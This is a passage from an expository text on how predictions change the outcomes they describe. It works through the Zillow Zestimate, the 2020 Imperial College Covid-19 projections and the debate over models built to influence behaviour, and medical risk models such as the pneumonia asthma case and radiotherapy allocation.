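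In Malik and Manzoor's model, sellers can end up worse off under full reliance on the algorithm than without it, if its errors are large compared with their own. Recent evidence on the actual Zestimate is more favourable. A study of Pittsburgh by Runshan Fu and four other researchers found that it reduced uncertainty and benefited buyers and sellers. The gains were largest in low-income neighbourhoods, even though the algorithm is sometimes less accurate there, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025). An estimate that influences prices can therefore help people despite its errors if they would otherwise have even less information.

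### When Zillow bought houses itself

In 2018 Zillow began acting directly on its algorithm's estimates, buying homes the algorithm rated as undervalued, renovating them and reselling them. It closed this business in 2021, according to America magazine. The losses were substantial. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026), a theoretical paper on housing markets, lists several explanations that fit the public record, including a turn in the market and operational mistakes, without choosing between them. Most of these explanations could be true even if Zillow's purchases did not change house prices.

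Ordinary forecast error can cause losses even when a firm is too small to affect the market. A firm that buys a house expecting prices to rise by 3% before it resells will lose money if they fall by 2%. *Fairness Drift* (2026) describes a similar error in property-tax valuations in the Chicago area. It attributes one disappointing revaluation, in 2023, to an algorithm that carried forward each neighbourhood's past price trend just as the trend reversed. Tax assessors do not buy the houses they value, so they cannot have caused the reversal by buying.

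Another possible cause is adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are the ones for whom it is too generous. Suppose a firm offers $400,000 for each of ten houses that look identical in its data. Five are worth $380,000 because of faults that only their owners know about, and the other five are worth $420,000. The owners of the better houses refuse, so the firm buys only the five faulty ones and loses $20,000 on each, even though its estimates were right on average.

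*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* adds the possibility that a model trained on sale prices overstates what a typical bidder thinks a house is worth, because the bidder who values a house most usually buys it. This is not a flaw in the Zestimate, which is meant to predict the sale price. It is also only a partial explanation for Zillow's losses, since a firm that resells a house can sell to the highest bidder too. The bias would hurt the firm most if there were fewer bidders when it resold the house.

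The purchases could also have changed prices. Each one removed a house from the market and added a sale price to the data, and when a firm buys at its own estimate, the sale makes the estimate appear exactly right. The explanations imply different patterns. If Zillow's buying had held prices up, prices should have weakened more after 2021 in the neighbourhoods where it had bought most than in similar neighbourhoods where it had bought little. A general forecast error would have caused losses wherever the market turned, however few houses Zillow had bought there. With adverse selection, the houses it bought would have resold for less than similar houses it never owned.

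Evidence from other investors shows that purchases guided by algorithms can move prices. Raymond (2024), in *The Market Effects of Algorithms*, studied four southern states where counties digitized their paper housing records at different times between 2009 and 2021. Digitization made it easier for investors to use algorithms, which need digital records. After a county digitized its records, purchases by investors using algorithms rose sixfold, to about 10% of all investor purchases. The average sale price of homes owned by members of racial minorities rose by 5%, compared with 1% for homes with White owners.

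Much of the change came from buyers who did not use algorithms. People buying a home to live in had paid about 5% less for minority-owned homes than for similar White-owned ones before the switch, and 3% less afterwards. Raymond suggests that they had to compete with the investors' bids, and that higher sale prices led later sellers to ask for more. Prices could also have risen because the algorithms led investors to overpay, so Raymond compared the investors' resale gains. They earned about as much on minority-owned homes as on White-owned ones, which suggests that human buyers had been undervaluing minority-owned homes and that the investors' purchases corrected part of the error.

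## Epidemic forecasts: the Imperial College report of March 2020

Zillow's algorithm updates and thousands of house sales let researchers measure how its estimates affected prices. The influence of an epidemic forecast is harder to measure, because a country goes through each epidemic only once. On 16 March 2020, with Covid-19 spreading fast in Britain, a team at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson published projections of how many people would die under different policies. Within days the British government abandoned its existing plan and adopted almost all the measures the team recommended. Fewer people died than in the team's worst scenario, and people still disagree about whether the scenario was wrong or the warning led to measures that prevented deaths.

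### What the team modelled

In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted a simulation built to plan for pandemic influenza. Its simulated people live in households, go to schools and workplaces, and meet others in the wider community. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work, and a third elsewhere. Using early data, mostly from China, the team assumed that each case infects 2.4 others at the start and that 0.9% of infected people die. They then adjusted the number of early infections until the simulation reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March.

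The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects. It falls as people recover and become immune. If everybody mixed evenly, an R of 2.4 would drop to 1 once about 58% of people were immune, and new cases would then start to decline. But people who were already infected would still pass the virus on, so the share eventually infected would be higher. In the simulation, it is 81% if nobody responds to the epidemic. In a population of about 65 million, a 0.9% death rate among those infected would then mean nearly half a million deaths. The simulation gives totals of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Demand for critical-care beds peaks at over 30 times the supply in both countries.

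The team compared two responses. Mitigation slows the epidemic but keeps R above 1, so that immunity builds up and eventually ends it. Suppression reduces R below 1 and keeps cases low until a vaccine is available. The table gives the results for Great Britain, which could provide about 5,000 critical-care beds in an emergency.

| Response | Deaths | Critical-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
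| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for over-70s | about 250,000 | about 60,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closing schools and universities | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

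The suppression figures cover two years, and the ranges depend mainly on how early distancing begins. For the United States, the best mitigation policy still led to 1.1–1.2 million deaths. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". They warned that infections would rebound if governments lifted the measures, and that distancing might be needed for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine was available, which could take 18 months or more.

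### Projection and prediction

Winsberg, a philosopher of science, distinguishes a prediction, which is about what will happen, from a projection, which is a counterfactual claim about what would happen if people made certain choices. A hospital manager ordering ventilators for next month needs a prediction, while a minister choosing between policies needs projections.

The figure of 510,000 was a projection for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". White writes in *How models change the world* that Ferguson admitted it was "never really going to happen".

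The scenario with 510,000 deaths in Britain assumed that nobody would react to the epidemic, even as hospitals filled up. Without the report, people would still have seen the news from Italy, some would have stayed at home, and the government might have imposed restrictions anyway. The pre-action target, the epidemic without the report, would therefore probably have caused fewer deaths than the scenario, even if the team was right about the virus. Subtracting the actual death toll from 510,000 therefore does not give the number of lives the report saved.

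In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) do not count the 510,000 figure as an ordinary self-defeating prediction, because acting on a counterfactual prediction cannot make it false. Reactions to the report could, however, make the projections for countries with restrictions false. The Imperial team assumed, for example, that general distancing would cut people's contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. If an alarming report makes people more careful than that, fewer will die than the team projected for the policy the government chose. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite a later analysis of the simulation's code, which found that the contact rate under distancing was one of the three inputs that most influenced the results.

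### How the report may have changed the epidemic

According to Van Basshuysen and colleagues, the report may have changed the course of the epidemic through scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch traced how the recommendations of the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) changed. Early on, SAGE listed measures that might serve various goals without saying which goal to pursue. By 9 March it was recommending that ministers slow the epidemic with some combination of measures from a list. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and two days later it made a single firm recommendation, to close schools immediately. A graph in the paper compared the demand for critical-care beds with the number available, and Birch suggests that some members may not have grasped the size of the gap before. The timing is consistent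 with the paper having influenced SAGE, but the epidemic was also getting worse during those two days.

The case that the report influenced government policy also rests largely on timing, because ministers changed course on the day it came out. Northcott (2022), in *Pandemic Modeling, Good and Bad*, calls the report one of the main factors that persuaded them, though several competing models were available. In autumn 2020 the government refused SAGE's increasingly urgent calls for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and van Basshuysen and colleagues think controversy over the Imperial projections may have contributed to the refusal.

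Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe the route through individual behaviour as more speculative. Official rules leave people a lot of freedom. Under a German rule that let a household meet one other person at a time, someone could see a different friend every night or only ever see the same one. People who have seen a frightening graph may choose the second option. They also cite two American studies from spring 2020, one of them on California's stay-at-home order, as evidence that people in many places reduced their contacts before any order took effect. So government orders cannot account for all of the change in behaviour. But people who stayed at home early may have been responding to local case numbers, television pictures of Italian hospitals or their employers' decisions rather than to a model.

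It is difficult to credit one report with any of this. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion about mitigation only in the few days before publication, after data from Italy and Britain doubled the expected demand for critical care and the health service became more certain of its limits. Other advisers with the same data might have reached the same conclusion. Many other countries had already imposed strict measures. The team's results had also informed British policy for some weeks before publication, so 16 March does not cleanly separate the period before their influence from the period after. Even a sudden drop in travel that week would be hard to attribute to the report, because the government changed course on the day it was published.

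*Contextualist model evaluation* (2023), a paper on models in finance, criticises van Basshuysen and colleagues for judging the epidemic model by too narrow a set of criteria. It also argues that tracing a model's influence takes careful historical study of each channel. For SAGE and the government, that would mean using dated drafts and minutes to check which decisions officials had already prepared when the Imperial results arrived. For the public, it would mean finding groups that saw the same case numbers and faced the same rules but differed in whether they had heard of the report.

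### What the death toll can and cannot show

*Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* counts the Imperial model among those that "wildly exaggerated" outcomes such as daily deaths. Defenders reply that deaths stayed lower because people acted. The number of deaths alone is not enough to settle this, because it depends on both the size of the original threat and the effect of the response. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people died. Changes in behaviour prevented about 80% of deaths if 510,000 people would have died with no response, but only half if 200,000 would have.

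The first account would not prove that the warning worked either, because people might have changed their behaviour just as much without it. Both verdicts could be true, since an exaggerated projection can frighten people into precautions that save lives.

The death toll to expect without a response was uncertain even on the team's own assumptions. The team estimated that 0.4% to 1.4% of infected people would die, which, if nothing else changed, would mean between about 230,000 and 790,000 deaths.

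A death toll can, however, refute an outright prediction. In late March, after lockdown had begun, Ferguson told Parliament that total deaths in the United Kingdom would reach about 20,000. Northcott notes that this was a huge underestimate. Another forecast from around the same time was too pessimistic. On 20 March government advisers, drawing on the Imperial work, wrote that London would very likely run out of intensive-care capacity by the end of the month, even if ministers added measures that day. Ministers added measures, and London did not run out. The forecast already allowed for new restrictions, so the restrictions alone do not explain the error, but Londoners may have cut their contacts by more than the advisers expected.

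A fairer test of the projections is to compare them with outcomes in places whose policies resembled the modelled ones. Winsberg uses Sweden, where a local group ran a closely related model, and Florida, which also had fairly mild measures. He argues that in most such cases the projections were too high and the deaths came more slowly than projected. Northcott adds that the model did badly in Africa, where far fewer people caught the virus than projected. Van Basshuysen and White have disputed parts of this record.

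Defenders can also point out that people in Sweden and Florida changed their behaviour voluntarily, which the team had expressly excluded from the worst scenario. Winsberg grants this but calls it "extremely convenient". Northcott replies that a model would be defective if no evidence could ever count against it. The comparison with Sweden shows that the projections were a poor guide to what happens under mild official measures, but it is not enough to establish whether the team misjudged the virus or left out what people would do unprompted.

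Measuring the parts of the model separately would help to tell these explanations apart. Blood tests for antibodies show how many people have had the virus, which lets researchers calculate the share who died. Surveys and phone-location data show how far people reduced their contacts. If the virus was as deadly and infectious as the team assumed but contacts fell further than expected, then behaviour explains why fewer people died than projected. If contacts fell only as much as the team assumed and deaths were still far below the projection for that policy, the model was wrong about the disease or how it spreads. Neither result would show why people reduced their contacts, or whether the report influenced them.

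According to van Basshuysen and colleagues, Joseph Friedman and other researchers compared international forecasts and found that models of this kind tend to overestimate transmission in their no-policy scenarios, because governments and individuals rarely let an epidemic grow unchecked. They proposed judging such models by the projected difference between having a policy and not having it. Ministers need to know this difference, but checking it still requires an estimate of what would have happened without the policy.

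Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, in *CovidSim Report 9*, released files for regenerating the report's tables, and the files received a certificate of reproducibility. This check of the computer code shows that other people can repeat the calculation, but it doesn't show that the assumptions were right.

Northcott concludes that the model had no value as evidence. People's responses to an epidemic differ between places and from month to month, so a modeller has to check each new case, whereas gravity works the same way everywhere and a model that has succeeded with one moon deserves some trust for the next. The Imperial model had no record of successful predictions. This is a good reason to distrust its exact totals, but not to dismiss its comparison between strategies. The model predicted that demand for critical-care beds would be at least eight times the supply under the best mitigation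 policy. Even if it had overstated demand by a factor of four, Britain would have needed at least twice as many beds as it had.

### Is influence a legitimate purpose of a model?

Van Basshuysen and colleagues propose judging epidemic models partly by their effects, good and bad. If the Imperial College report saved lives by alarming people, that could count in its favour. They compare the report to a doctor's warning that a patient will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking and drinking and exercises more. If the patient changes his habits and lives, nobody calls the doctor incompetent. A model's bad effects may include drawing attention to deaths and hospital beds and away from economic and psychological harm. They would judge a model this way only after its effects have occurred. They say scientists should not build or choose a model for the behaviour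 it will produce, a practice they call "wishful modelling".

Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, went further and argued that changing what a model describes can be a proper purpose of the model from the start. Economists already use models this way to design auctions, school admissions and organ-donor matching. They model a set of rules, and a government or other institution then adopts them so that people behave as the model describes. The economists succeed if the auction raises money or more patients receive kidneys.

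Accurate prediction is not enough for success in this sense. Suppose a modeller advises a government to pay people to get vaccinated and correctly predicts how many will do so. If the same number would have got vaccinated without payment, the prediction was right but the advice had no effect on vaccination.

Winsberg and his co-author Stephanie Harvard wrote that influence "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", and that treating it as one would be "a serious threat to democratic decision making". They argue that lockdowns save lives but also close schools and businesses, and that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh these effects. Citizens and their representatives need honest estimates to make that choice. A scientist who builds a model to push them towards lockdown has already made the choice for them, without accurate estimates. In a separate essay, Winsberg calls this "unacceptably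 circular", because the model is supposed to help people find the best policy.

He also quotes two researchers who claimed that the Imperial team included worst cases that would never happen in order to spur leaders into action. The report does not support this claim. The team called the worst scenario unlikely, set out many others, and based its recommendation on the failure of mitigation. Winsberg and Harvard's point about costs applies more directly to the report. Ferguson and colleagues stated that they had not considered the economic or ethical implications of either strategy, yet they concluded that only one was viable. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?* puts the British government's spending on these and other Covid measures at £410 billion, over three times the year's budget for the health service in England. Some of that spending would have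 happened without the report, but the figure shows that a recommendation based only on deaths and hospital beds can leave out large costs.

Winsberg has also argued that epidemiologists bear special responsibility for the harm their advice does, because they claimed expertise that pundits lack. Streicher and Broadbent (2022), in *Blame or reflection?*, welcomed this argument as an addition to their own work on lockdowns in very poor communities, where many people doubted a lockdown could be sustained. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, raise the possibility of involving the public in the value judgements that go into a model.

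Van Basshuysen replied that Winsberg and Harvard were really objecting to deception. A minister weighs the benefits and drawbacks of a policy before it has had any effect, so the model's later influence cannot distort the calculation. A scientist may publish an honest estimate of the risk of infection in the hope that more people will be vaccinated, which helps people decide, but exaggerating the risk for the same purpose would be wrong. This is a good answer where the scientist is honest, but an honest scientist still has to choose which results to emphasise, and the Imperial team could truthfully have opened a press conference with either its projection of 510,000 deaths or its projection of 39,000.

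Donal Khosrowi, one of van Basshuysen's co-authors in 2021, has proposed a principle of "orthogonality" for choices like this one. As Ortmann (2025) describes it in *Performative Paternalism*, modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they would like to see. For the Imperial team, one test would be whether colleagues who opposed lockdowns would have chosen the same assumptions and headline. Khosrowi admits that the principle is more of an aspiration than a solution. He also argues that building the public's expected response into a model does not free scientists from responsibility, because models with and without the response may lead to different outcomes, and someone has to choose between them.

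Ortmann finds four possible wrongs in using a model to steer people. Scientists may present persuasion as neutral description, take over decisions that belong to politicians, give a false picture of the epidemic, and impose an outcome that some people reject. Ortmann calls this combination performative paternalism, in which scientists make decisions for people's supposed good without their consent.

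Yet Ortmann does not think scientists can avoid the problem by judging a model's influence only afterwards. Someone who can foresee that a publication will do harm should not have to pretend otherwise. Even the doctor in the analogy thinks ahead, because the warning is meant to change the patient's habits. Sticking to projections does not always help either. An economist might correctly say that a bank will fail if 10% of its customers withdraw their money. If the statement frightens customers, withdrawals by 5% may be enough to start a run.

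Ortmann thinks much of the quarrel comes from using "performativity" for two activities. Performativity is obviously a legitimate purpose if it includes truthfully telling people the consequences of their choices. But if the word covers only other kinds of influence, defending it can sound like defending lies.

Ortmann also defends paternalism in one situation, where a model is already causing harm. Suppose a model of climate policy shows every country gaining by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe it, they may stop trying to cooperate, which would make its prediction come true. Scientists who discover this can keep using the model, say nothing, or switch to another. Each option affects the climate, and none has everyone's consent, so Ortmann concludes that at least one must be justified.

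The argument shows that scientists sometimes cannot avoid having an influence, but it does not show that they may hide their reasons. Ortmann replies that open disclosure is sometimes impractical, for example in a short summary for policymakers. The Imperial team had room to disclose its reasons. Its report said in one sentence that the worst scenario was unlikely, and another sentence could have said that the team hoped to prevent it. Ortmann takes no position on whether epidemiologists in 2020 were in the situation that the argument describes.

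### Concentrated influence

In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen argues that the distribution of influence is more of a danger than influence itself. A prediction's performative power is its ability to change what it describes. It depends on how many people hear the prediction, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to them. An unknown blogger's prediction of a bank failure has almost none, while the same prediction from a famous economist may start a run. In principle, a researcher could measure this power as the difference between what happens with the prediction and what would have happened without it. For the Imperial report, that would mean comparing the actual epidemic with the one Britain would have had if the team had published nothing.

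Van Basshuysen calls performative power concentrated when it exceeds what the quality of the work deserves. One example is a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked public debt above 90% of national income to a shrinking economy. Governments used it to justify spending cuts, and other economists published similar results. The graduate student Thomas Herndon and two co-authors later found a spreadsheet error and flaws in the method. A whole discipline can also have too much influence. Van Basshuysen cites Simon Lohse and Stefano Canali, who argue that epidemiologists dominated Covid policy and that governments should have listened more to social scientists.

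The Imperial report reached a huge audience, many people believed it, and it concerned their lives. Its quality determines whether its power was concentrated in van Basshuysen's sense. Northcott thinks it had far more influence than it deserved, but someone who thinks its comparison of strategies was sound could consider the same influence justified. Van Basshuysen offers no test for deciding such cases, so evidence on the report's accuracy is still needed.

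A government could consult several independent teams, along with people who can estimate the harm from school closures and lost work, rather than ask scientists to avoid influence. This would not necessarily reduce the total effect of science on behaviour. If most forecasts are wrongly reassuring, a better one that people believe instead may lead more of them to stay at home.

Van Basshuysen holds scientists responsible for the quality of their predictions and for harm they can foresee. He thinks universities, journals, the press and political institutions share responsibility for how much power a prediction gains, because epidemiologists could hardly have foreseen the sudden demand for their forecasts in early 2020. Scientists still bear some of that responsibility, in his view, because they choose how to word their findings, and a confident statement of an extreme view attracts more attention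 than a careful one.

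## Choosing whom to treat by predicted survival: pneumonia and radiotherapy

Hospitals treat thousands of patients with similar illnesses every year, so a medical model is easier to check against known outcomes than an epidemic forecast. But those outcomes include the effects of the treatment patients received. If doctors use the model to change who gets treatment, its accuracy on old records may be a poor guide to how later patients will fare.

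### Pneumonia patients who seemed safe to send home

In the 1990s a research group in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia had led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and home treatment would be cheaper and, for mild cases, more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of predicting which patients would die. The group had records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They built the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died.

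The group cared most about mistakes among the patients that a model rated as safe. Whichever method the group used, fewer than 1.5% of patients died among the roughly 30% of test patients that the model rated safest. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, worked on the same data with a program that produces readable rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, then high risk". The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" patients to die. One set of rules met that standard, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 test patients it rated as low risk. Going by those ratings, a third of the patients could have stayed at home.

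But every patient in the data had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. They stated this assumption in their paper. Ambrosino and colleagues made the same assumption and planned to check it against records that included patients treated at home.

For people with asthma, the assumption was probably false. Rich Caruana, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, later explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The rule-learning program had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes breathing harder, so doctors would expect the opposite. The rule arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so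 effective that fewer of them died. In a talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek medical help sooner.

### Right about the old policy, dangerous under a new one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, and that 20% would die if they stayed at home. A model built on the hospital records predicts a 4% risk of death for them, which is accurate on new records from the same hospitals. If the hospitals then start sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 5%, sixteen more asthma patients in every hundred will die.

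The model was right about the pre-action target, the outcome if nobody acts on the model. In a hospital, that outcome includes the effects of treatment, because doctors were treating patients before the model existed. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". A doctor considering sending a patient home needs to know the risk at home, but the hospital records don't include outcomes for patients treated there.

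The same forecast can be useful to someone who does not decide on treatment. In another talk, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers. An insurer may only want to know how many customers will die under the usual care, and for that purpose the low figure for asthma patients is correct. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, respond similarly to colleagues who had warned that prediction models without a causal basis could be useless or harmful. They say such models are meant to estimate a person's chance of an outcome, not the effect of changing something. The reply is fair, but it does not help a hospital that withholds care because the predicted risk is low.

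If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, the forecast of low risk would have been self-defeating. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, point out that the resulting deaths would at least have alerted doctors that something was wrong. However, that depends on someone counting the deaths. The Pittsburgh data recorded only deaths in hospital, and records of that kind would have missed deaths at home.

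Nobody knows how large the danger was. Caruana and colleagues do not compare asthma patients who went to intensive care with similar ones who did not. People with asthma may have survived more often partly because they came in sooner, when they were less ill. That part of their advantage might have lasted if they had been sent home, but the rest would have disappeared without intensive care.

### How the group found the pattern

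The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose hundreds of weights are very hard to interpret. On one set of pneumonia records, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each input its own weight. On the 14,199 patients, the network's advantage was only about 0.02. The group reasoned that if the rule-learning program had learned the asthma pattern, the network had too.

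The researchers could have dealt with the asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about similar patterns they could not see. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received unusually intensive care, which would lead the network to recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore decided to go ahead only with models that people could read, even if these were less accurate. Logistic regression also gave asthma patients a lower risk, but someone could find the weight for asthma and change it. No hospital used the network to send patients home.

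About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model. It fits a separate curve for the effect of each input, adds a few combinations of two inputs, and sums the results. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care. The summary of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease. It suggests that the 1990s network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart disease, which nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about them.

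A readable model makes such a pattern easier to find, but the records don't contain the correct number to replace it. Suppose 11% of otherwise similar patients without asthma die in hospital. If an editor deletes the effect of asthma from the model, asthma patients get a risk of about 11%, although in the invented example 20% would die at home. The editor would need information from outside the records to raise the figure to 20%. Readers are also most likely to notice patterns that contradict what they already believe. If good care had made a dangerous condition look less dangerous than it is, but the model still showed a raised risk, readers would see what they expected and could easily miss the error.

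### Past treatment in other medical models

Similar problems affect models that doctors use today. British family doctors use QRISK3, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke, to help decide who should take statins. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers did not account for people starting statins during the study. Someone may therefore have a low score because similar people went on to take statins, so the score does not show that the person would be safe without them.

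Adding treatment to the inputs does not necessarily help. Researchers in New Zealand developed a model of heart disease and stroke from the records of more than 400,000 people, and one of its inputs is whether the person takes drugs for high blood pressure. For one woman who smokes and takes the drugs, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the answer about the drugs to "no", the predicted risk drops to 8%. This drop is not a reason for her to stop taking them. Doctors prescribe these drugs to people who have had high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease. The model does not include that history, so the answer "yes" partly stands for it.

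Building the model only from untreated people, or only from treated people, is not enough either, because doctors had reasons for choosing whom to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would fare on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. A model like this can estimate how likely a patient is to survive on the machine, but not how likely the same patient is to survive without it.

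### When a doctor's suspicion becomes an input

In the pneumonia records, doctors' decisions affected the outcomes, but such decisions can also affect a model's inputs. A doctor who suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, may order a blood test for lactate. A model that uses the order as an input may predict sepsis well partly because the doctor already suspects it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn that hospitals may mistake such a model's accuracy for an ability to spot illness before doctors do.

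They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activities of the care team. These models had no laboratory results, vital signs or doctors' notes, but predicted nearly as well as published models that used full medical records. Another study tested an early sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software. The model had an AUC of 0.62 when the researchers counted all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

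The problem is less severe in some models. The AUCs of an updated version of Epic's model fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 in a similar test. Yang and colleagues caution against using the size of such a drop to measure how much a model's performance depends on doctors' judgement, because leaving out the later predictions also changes which patients are in the test and how far ahead the model has to predict.

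Standard checks for data leakage do not catch this problem, because they test for information that would not have been available at the time of the prediction, and the doctor's order is already in the record by then. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes a related difficulty with written notes, which may mention a planned decision before anyone carries it out. Removing notes written after the prediction would not remove these mentions.

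A model that depends on doctors' suspicions may be least useful where patients need it most, such as in a hospital where busy staff order few tests. It could also fail to raise an alert if doctors began waiting for one before ordering a lactate test, because the order is what triggers the alert. If hospitals intend to use a model before the first recorded suspicion or relevant order, Yang and colleagues recommend testing it on that period.

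### Radiotherapy for patients with the best forecasts

Sending asthma patients home would have made the pneumonia model's predictions wrong, but a model can also do harm while its measured accuracy improves. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A medical centre offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who would benefit most.

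In this invented example, each group has 100 patients. Of the patients with slow tumours, 70 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 65 without it. Of those with fast tumours, 50 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 25 without it. The model was built when everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 70% survival for the slow group and 50% for the fast group.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-tumour survivors | Fast-tumour survivors | All survivors (of 200) | AUC |
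|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
| Only the slow group | 70 | 25 | 95 | 0.73 |
| Only the fast group | 65 | 50 | 115 | 0.58 |

When everyone gets treatment, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 3,500 of these pairs, the survivor has a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranks them correctly. In another 4,600, both patients have the same forecast, and each pair counts as half a correct ranking. The AUC is therefore (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60. Under the new policy, 95 patients survive and 105 die. The model ranks 5,250 of the 9,975 pairs correctly and ties on 3,975, so the AUC is about 0.73.

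The model has become better at ranking patients because 25 more of the 100 patients with fast tumours die, which widens the gap between the groups. The centre could have halved the number of treatments with far fewer extra deaths by treating only the fast group. Five more patients would have died than when everyone got treatment, and the AUC would have dropped slightly, to 0.58. If the centre chose between the two policies by AUC, it would choose the one with 20 more deaths.

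Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its treatment threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new policy is at least as high as under the old one. They call it harmful to a group if that group's outcomes are worse than before. Their definition of "self-fulfilling" concerns only ranking, while the definition given earlier concerns the predicted value. In the example, the model predicted 50% survival for the fast group, but the new policy lowered it to 25%. By the earlier definition, that forecast was self-defeating, even though the ranking looked better.

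Their main result is that a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful in ordinary circumstances. The proof covers a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, and both treatment and outcome are yes-or-no. Before the model, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only the group with the higher forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose the model forecasts survival and the treatment improves survival in both groups. If everyone was treated before, the group with the lower forecast now loses the treatment and its survival falls. If no one was treated before, the group with the higher forecast now gets the treatment and its survival rises. The survival gap between the groups widens and the AUC rises in both cases, but only withdrawing treatment does harm.

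This result holds however accurate the model was before it came into use, so a careful test on old records offers no protection. *From algorithms to action* (2024), an earlier paper by van Amsterdam and four co-authors, argues that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models has the same weakness. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated a range of treatment effects. Some models were both harmful and self-fulfilling even when the treatment effects were not extreme, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

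The simulations show that such harm is possible, but they do not measure how often it happens in hospitals. Doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid burdening patients with treatment that is unlikely to help. This is reasonable if patients with poor forecasts gain little from treatment, but harmful if they gain a lot. A forecast of survival does not show how much they would gain.

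Evidence from outside medicine shows that people with poor forecasts can benefit most from help. Zezulka and Genin report that, in their earlier analysis of Swiss records on unemployed people, those at high risk of staying out of work had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

The effect can also grow when engineers retrain the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients who have severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. A new version of the model, fitted to those deaths, predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these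 patients, but the hospital would have no record of the improvement because it never offered them the treatment.

### What a change in AUC reveals

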